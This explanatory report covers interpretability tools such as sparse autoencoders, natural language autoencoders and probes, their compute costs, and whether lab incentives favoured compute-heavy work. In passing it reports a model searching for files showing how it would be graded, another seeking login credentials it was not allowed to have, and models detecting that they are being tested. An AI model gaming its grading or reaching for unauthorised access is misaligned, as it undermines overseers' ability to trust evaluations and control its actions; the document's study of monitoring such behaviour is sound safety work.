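Anthropic has published a compute figure for training an NLA on an open model, Gemma 3 27B. Reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, and raised the explained variance from 38% to 71%. This excludes the initial training on summaries. As a rough comparison, training ByteDance's cross-layer transcoder for the much smaller Qwen3-8B would take about 5,000 GPU-hours.

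NLAs also need far fewer activations than SAEs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one for Qwen3-8B, trained for 500 steps with a batch size of 256. That is at most 128,000 activations, which would fit in about 2 gigabytes, while the activations for a typical Gemma Scope SAE filled about 100 TiB. The researchers generated eight descriptions for each activation. Assuming 500 tokens per description, reinforcement learning would take at most about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, close to the compute used to train one Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents.

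Running an NLA takes far more compute than running an SAE. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so each description takes roughly 500 times as much arithmetic as the model used on that token. Computing the latents of the Gemma Scope SAE adds only about 5% to the model's arithmetic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs impractical for more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript, and infeasible for monitoring every token while a production model trains. They think SAEs or linear probes might be able to monitor every token.

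A laboratory may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested existing verbalizers, without further training, on twelve fine-tuned models that were hiding a secret word. The word appeared in the verbalizers' output at 14% to 27% of positions. That is useful if an auditor can sample many positions, since training a new verbalizer for each copy would take more compute than the audit.

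### What Anthropic uses on current models

Anthropic used all these kinds of tools on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic describes an SAE at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The company also used an activation verbalizer, steering, and vectors for emotions and personality traits.

Anthropic mainly used the SAE to monitor training. It listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and used contrasting examples to find latents for them. It then sampled transcripts during training and flagged those in which a latent's highest activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as fiction about a deceptive character, and people then reviewed the most worrying. In one transcript, a latent for strategic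 manipulation fired while the model searched the computer for files that might show how its work would be graded, and the model eventually found them.

Anthropic had not run this kind of monitoring at such a scale before. An ordinary probe might have done much of the same monitoring, since Anthropic had already chosen the concepts and built contrasting examples for them. Unlike a probe, an SAE also lets reviewers look at latents nobody put on the list, and Anthropic added some to the list after noticing them in individual transcripts.

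Strengthening latents gave less predictable results. In one case, the model had been searching for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. When Anthropic strengthened a latent for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. Weakening the latent also reduced the searching, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means. Someone who assumed that a "risky code" latent causes risky behaviour would have expected strengthening it to increase the searching.

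To detect whether the model was aware of being tested, Anthropic relied on the verbalizer and on vectors from contrasting prompts. The verbalizer, together with what the model said openly, indicated this awareness in 7.6% of the turns in simulated safety tests, and in most of those turns the model had not mentioned it. In about 2,700 turns from real use inside the company, the verbalizer detected it only seven times. A probe made from contrasting prompts was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

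Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour, but described them as unwieldy on long transcripts. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations to look through. The team tried averaging the activations over a whole turn before giving them to an SAE, which would leave about 100. On an open Qwen model, a Claude judge preferred the averaged latents as a description of the turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy compared with 95%, because averaging loses specific words.

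Anthropic continued to examine the internals of its later models, an approach known as white-box analysis. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes such analyses in discussing how reliable the safety assessment is. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) again listed interpretability research among the company's methods. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, which gives Anthropic a practical reason to keep looking inside them.

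### OpenAI, Goodfire and other groups

OpenAI also kept using SAEs after its GPT-4 study, most notably to find the "misaligned persona" latent in GPT-4o. But in November 2025, Leo Gao, who had led that study, and colleagues took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

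The researchers then gave these models simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They removed every part that a task didn't need and studied the circuits that remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with roughly the same performance. People could follow some of them from beginning to end, which is rarely possible with a dictionary that leaves part of the activation unexplained.

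But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. The team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. An SAE can be added to an existing model, whereas this method mostly requires building a new, much weaker one. Gao and colleagues had only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

Goodfire expanded its work on SAEs after Google DeepMind had cut back, with SAEs for DeepSeek R1 and work on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. It has also studied ways to split a model's weights, as well as its activations, into understandable parts. Alibaba's Qwen team released hundreds of SAEs in 2026. Other researchers are trying to make existing SAEs easier to use. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to explain a latent from its direction alone. Once trained, the model doesn't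 need examples of text that activate the latent, which could avoid one of the largest data-processing jobs in an SAE project.

### Did spending on heavy infrastructure fall?

Google DeepMind moved research time away from SAE design, but Gemma Scope 2 shows that its infrastructure spending did not fall immediately. The company has not published figures showing whether spending fell after the release.

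Anthropic moved at least some of its spending to other methods, first to cross-layer transcoders in 2025 and then to NLAs, while still using SAEs. Its published NLA cost is for Gemma, not Claude, so its total spending could have risen or fallen. NLAs need much less storage than large SAEs, but they have to generate text every time someone uses them.

OpenAI moved some of its effort to sparse-weight models, which have so far been small but need much more compute to train than ordinary models of the same ability. Goodfire was still investing in large-scale SAE infrastructure when it recorded Kimi's activations. Alibaba's releases show that its Qwen team took up large SAE projects after Google DeepMind had made such work a lower priority. Neither OpenAI nor Goodfire has published its total spending on interpretability, and Alibaba has not disclosed what its SAE projects cost.

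## Did laboratory conditions push interpretability toward compute-heavy methods?

No laboratory has published its yearly spending on interpretability, so the only evidence is indirect, such as hiring notices, paper counts and researchers' accounts of their own choices. The question also combines three claims, some of which could be true without the others.

The first claim is that leading interpretability work came to need much more infrastructure. Testing it requires figures on compute, staff or engineering from before and after the change. The second is that conditions inside the laboratories caused this, which would require evidence that the same researchers would have chosen differently elsewhere, or that they chose large projects for reasons other than the science. The third is that large projects displaced less resource-intensive and more useful work. Testing that would require knowing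 how the same staff and machines would otherwise have been used.

### How heavy did the work become?

In a June 2024 call for engineers, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that its early papers, including the 2022 study of toy models, had needed "relatively little engineering", but that it now expected engineering to be one of the major bottlenecks to progress. The team had 18 members and wanted to add at least five senior engineers and two managers, which would make it nearly 40% larger. Anthropic had a reason to stress the need for engineers in a recruiting post, but the growth of the team's training data, from what fitted on one GPU to 100 terabytes, supports the point.

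In April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on SAEs. Most of the work it reported at the time was small in scale. The researchers used SAEs to decompose steering vectors, trained SAEs on toy models, and tried replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a slower search for the right latents while keeping its dictionary. Gemma Scope, a far larger project, came out that summer.

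Paper counts are weaker evidence on this question. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability, the second-largest category after improving human feedback, which had 31. But they sorted the papers by topic, so a paper on toy networks counts as much as the study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The 24% may also overstate interpretability's share of the companies' safety research, because they can publish interpretability work with little risk but have reason to keep some work on attacks and defences private.

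A later survey separates the methods. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers public work from that year, and its companion page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* counts the papers in each category. These are the categories that matter most here:

| Category | Papers listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding (SAEs and their relatives) | 44 |
| Reverse engineering of circuits | 33 |
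| Activation engineering (such as steering) | 15 |
| Monitoring concepts inside a model | 11 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |

Sparse coding is the largest of the page's 14 categories, with about 22% of the entries. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked on it, compared with 100 to 200 for reverse engineering. The review's page *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives 30 to 60 for that approach, which applies light tools such as probes and steering to specific safety problems.

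These numbers are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and some papers appear in more than one category. A paper on sparse coding also didn't necessarily use much compute, since researchers can download an SAE that somebody else trained. The review therefore shows that SAEs were popular in 2025, but not how much of the field's work was compute-heavy.

"Compute-heavy" is also relative. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that interpretability needs "unusually low amounts of compute" compared with much of the research on making models more capable, because nobody has to train a language model. The largest projects at the three laboratories clearly became more compute-heavy between 2022 and 2024, but it is much less clear that the typical interpretability project did.

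### What working in a laboratory encourages

The most direct evidence on causes is a remark in Google DeepMind's December 2025 account of its strategy. The team says that when choosing projects it considers its access to frontier models, their training data and lots of compute, and looks for projects it is better placed to do than outsiders are. This gives a laboratory team a reason to choose a large project even when a small one would be just as informative, because someone else can do the small one. Delaney and colleagues think universities may suit interpretability well because improving its techniques doesn't require the largest models.

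A laboratory is also concerned with the safety of its own models, and a technique that works only on a toy network is of little use for that. Anthropic's team said it planned its research around the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits Anthropic to reaching certain safety milestones before it develops or deploys more capable models.

Yet large models can also push researchers toward simple methods. Google DeepMind kept to reading and prompting in its shutdown investigation partly because more elaborate methods took a lot of resources to apply to a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team has also found that added complexity brings more settings to tune and more places for bugs. These problems are worse on frontier models, where experiments are slow, and worse still for anything that has to run in a product.

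Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic is another example. They were among the first to examine the internals of new Claude models. Google DeepMind thinks this early access let them explore freely, since they were likely to find something interesting. Their work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lack of access to Claude, rather than lack of compute, would have kept most outsiders from running that experiment.

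Engineering culture probably favoured SAEs. Nanda told Wiblin that the central lesson of the past decade of machine learning is that very capable systems come from a simple idea and millions of dollars' worth of GPUs. SAEs are also a simple idea that researchers can scale up, and their training loss falls predictably as they grow, so a team can roughly estimate the final loss before starting a large run. At Anthropic, the people who planned experiments often also wrote the infrastructure, which must have made large runs easier to attempt. However, no one at a laboratory has said that these were the reasons for funding a large SAE.

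### Reputation and business

Delaney and colleagues list three incentives for companies to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Interpretability could help with all three. For instance, many governments were considering rules that would require explanations of important decisions made with AI. When Anthropic announced its one-layer result in 2023, it hoped the work would eventually improve safety and reliability, which it considered essential for businesses and society to adopt AI.

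The press also covered interpretability in March 2025, when *Fortune* ran a story by Kahn (2025), *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*. Google DeepMind announced the same month that it was cutting back SAE research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that business incentives increasingly shape what the leading companies study as they race to sell their systems, but its argument is about corporate research in general, and SAEs are at most a small part of that.

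None of these incentives specifically favours compute-heavy methods. A probe that catches harmful requests makes a product safer and needs almost no compute, and a regulator who wants an explanation has no reason to prefer one that took petabytes of storage. Publicity is the most likely exception, because "tens of millions of features in a commercial model" makes a better headline than a linear classifier.

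### Casper's criticism

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the publicity argument on the day Anthropic published its Claude 3 Sonnet study in May 2024. He praised the experiments but said he was starting to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability research was better explained by "safety washing" than by practical safety. The term means work that makes a company look safe without making it safer.

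About two weeks earlier, Casper had published ten predictions of what the study would achieve, with a probability for each. He judged that it had achieved three. For example, it had found latents relevant to safety, but it had not used them to remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. Under his scoring rule, the study gained 1 − p points if it achieved something he had given probability p, and lost p points if it did not. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the study had fallen short of his expectations.

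The total of −0.74 is the number of achievements minus the sum of the ten probabilities. Casper had therefore expected about 3.74 achievements and counted 3, a gap that could easily be chance. His more serious complaint was that Anthropic's evidence relied on hand-picked examples in places where success was easy to find, and did not compare SAEs with the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour.

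Casper also objected to the promotion of the work. Anthropic did not submit it to peer review, its staff publicized it widely, and a *New York Times* article appeared alongside it. He suspected that Anthropic's earlier publicity had helped lead the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to tell policymakers that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black boxes.

Several people replied to him. One pointed out that Anthropic had never called the problem solved, and that Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability work, had told the *Times* that many challenges remained. On this view, the investors were to blame for the false claim. Casper agreed that this was largely fair, but still thought that sweeping statements about interpretable features in large models had helped create the misunderstanding.

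Another reader asked whether steering Claude with SAE latents already counted as a practical use. Casper answered that a proper test would involve first listing the desired changes, then trying to make them with SAEs and with rival methods. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult because SAEs need so much compute before anyone can use them.

A third reply was that only Anthropic could find out whether SAEs worked on Claude, and it had done so, while outsiders could run the tests Casper wanted on open models. The same commenter said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic did not run more rigorous tests within a year.

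Anthropic did follow up. By October 2024 it had compared SAE classifiers with classifiers on raw activations, with mixed results, and had reported that steering Claude to reduce bias could make it perform worse. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to publish these findings. Outside groups ran the comparisons on steering and unlearning, where SAEs mostly did worse than other methods. Casper's doubts about usefulness have therefore held up better than his suspicion about motives. Even if he was right about the motives, they would better explain how Anthropic presented its results than why it trained a dictionary with 34 million latents.

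### The scientific reason to scale up

In late 2023, nobody knew whether an SAE would find anything sensible in a large model, and no experiment on a one-layer model could settle the question. One commenter on Casper's post noted that training might fail at a larger scale, but that SAEs might also work better because a large model has more room and so needs less superposition.

Anthropic describes increasing its spending in steps. The team did not know at first whether SAEs would work, but it grew more confident as its experiments succeeded and built more infrastructure for larger ones. It says it waits for an idea to show some success before investing heavily in infrastructure for it, because many ideas fail. One would expect a team following the evidence to behave this way, but its decisions also depend on what it counts as success. At the time, that mostly meant latents that people could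 name and a falling loss.

Interest in the method didn't begin in the laboratories either. Kantamneni and Engels, who led their probing study from MIT, cite uses of dictionary learning on language models from 2018 and 2021. In 2023 a participant in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, was working on SAEs. By 2025 many of the 44 papers on sparse coding came from academic or independent groups. Under "funded by", Arb Research wrote "everyone, roughly" and gave as examples the frontier laboratories and two charitable funders, Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund.

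Many people outside companies also study SAEs, which suggests that pressures peculiar to companies are not the main reason for studying them. But outsiders may be following the laboratories. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety and reliability research than any of the major US universities it tracks. The laboratories also follow one another. Google DeepMind modelled its April 2024 update on Anthropic's monthly ones and used part of it to test Anthropic's latest training tricks. The team found that one of these, a new way of reviving dead latents, worked less well than the older method until they modified it.

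Influence of this kind could explain how quickly SAEs spread after 2023, but not the earlier work. Most plausibly, many researchers found the idea scientifically attractive, and laboratories then took it to a scale that hardly anyone else could afford. It is hard to judge whether the laboratories would have stopped at a smaller scale under different conditions. Google DeepMind's team denies being under pressure to prove its worth to Google and says it has a lot of autonomy. Employees might say this even if it were untrue, but the denial is somewhat easier to believe because the team had just publicly criticized its own expensive research.

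### Google DeepMind's review of its own research

That criticism is the best evidence that the large projects had drawbacks beyond their computing bills. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would provide an understandable description of any activation. The researchers later thought they had made "significant tactical errors". They felt that the six months after Anthropic's one-layer study had taught them little about whether that hope was realistic.

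Researchers showed that SAEs could be applied to frontier models without the method failing, and they found designs with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Zero error would have been ideal but was never likely, and they could not say how low a nonzero error had to be before an SAE became useful, or what it would be useful for.

The team learned much more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, than from tracking reconstruction and sparsity. It doubts that it could have concluded with any confidence from those two metrics that the field was putting too much into SAEs.

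The dates suggest that this is an argument about measurement more than about the amount of compute used. The six months in question ended around April 2024, before Gemma Scope came out and while the team was still reporting mostly small experiments. A researcher who judged a tiny SAE by its reconstruction error would have had the same trouble interpreting the result. Once the large SAEs existed, the tests that changed the team's mind needed little compute.

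Other researchers had the same measurement problem. Kantamneni and Engels found that newer SAE designs had improved reconstruction without a matching improvement in probing. Researchers often score how understandable an SAE is by averaging the scores of randomly chosen latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that this method is flawed because it gives a latent that fires once in a thousand tokens the same weight as one that fires all the time.

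The average score across latents can be misleading. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents. Of these, 9,900 are easy to understand, and each fires on one token in a thousand. The other 100 make no sense, and each fires on one token in five. The average score would suggest that 99% of the SAE is understandable, but on a typical token about 10 of the understandable latents are active along with 20 of the others, so two-thirds of the active latents make no sense. Smith and colleagues tried weighting each latent's score by how often it fires, which would expose this problem.

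Compute still matters, because pursuing a bad measure wastes more resources when the work is compute-heavy. Improving the wrong number on a small model might waste a week of a team's time. Training hundreds of SAEs to improve it also wastes a great deal of hardware and engineering time, and the team may then be reluctant to ask whether the number was worth improving. For anyone who wants a rough tool for exploring a model rather than a complete list of its concepts, this favours the less compute-heavy SAEs that Smith and colleagues asked for.

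### Did cheaper work lose out?

Probes and steering vectors need almost no compute, so training SAEs can't have left them short of it. If SAE training took anything from these methods, it was people's time and attention.

There are some signs that simple methods got too little attention. In the online discussion where Marks and Nanda debated the 2025 results, one participant recalled comparing several simple methods during the 2023 MATS programme. Linear probes classified text well but were no good for steering, while subtracting the average activation of one class from that of another worked well for both. These results appeared only as one figure in a later paper on a broader subject, and the participant thought they deserved more attention. The researchers did not include SAEs in the comparison because they were so new. If they had, some of the disappointing results of 2025 might have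 come sooner.

This supports the view that the field undervalued simple baselines, but it doesn't show that laboratories were to blame. Google DeepMind sees "a strong bias" toward exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques among interpretability researchers in general, including its own. Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability as a whole attracts too many people compared with other kinds of safety research, partly because its puzzles are appealing and its teaching materials are better.

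If he is right, some of the neglected work may have been outside interpretability. Delaney and colleagues found no papers by the three companies on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers, and only one on deliberately building misaligned models to study. They thought the companies' incentive to build such models was unlikely to grow much. Yet by 2025 Google DeepMind was moving interpretability researchers toward studying models trained to deceive, so the large SAE projects had at most delayed its work on them.

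The laboratories also did a good deal of work that needed little compute. Google DeepMind was studying steering vectors in April 2024, when scaling SAEs was one of its main goals. After their test on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues suggested linear probes as a low-compute way to monitor frontier models, and the team moved its effort away from SAE design. This change shows that Google DeepMind did not favour compute-heavy methods regardless of results, although it might have changed sooner with better measures.

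### What budgets would settle

The spending figures that companies publish are of little help. According to Arb Research, Google DeepMind reported spending £1.3 billion in 2024, but this excludes most of the real total, including the compute for Gemini. The figure also doesn't separate interpretability from other research, or SAEs from probes.

The most useful record would be a yearly breakdown of each interpretability team's compute and staff time by method, starting before 2023. SAE projects could have displaced considerable other work if existing researchers gave up projects to join them, but may have displaced very little if the teams Added engineers specifically to build SAE infrastructure who would not otherwise have worked on interpretability.

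It would also help to know how the laboratories allocate hardware, because training a large SAE on otherwise idle chips sacrifices much less than delaying another experiment to train it. Records of proposals that managers rejected would be more revealing still, because they would show whether projects that needed little compute were harder to get approved than compute-heavy ones.
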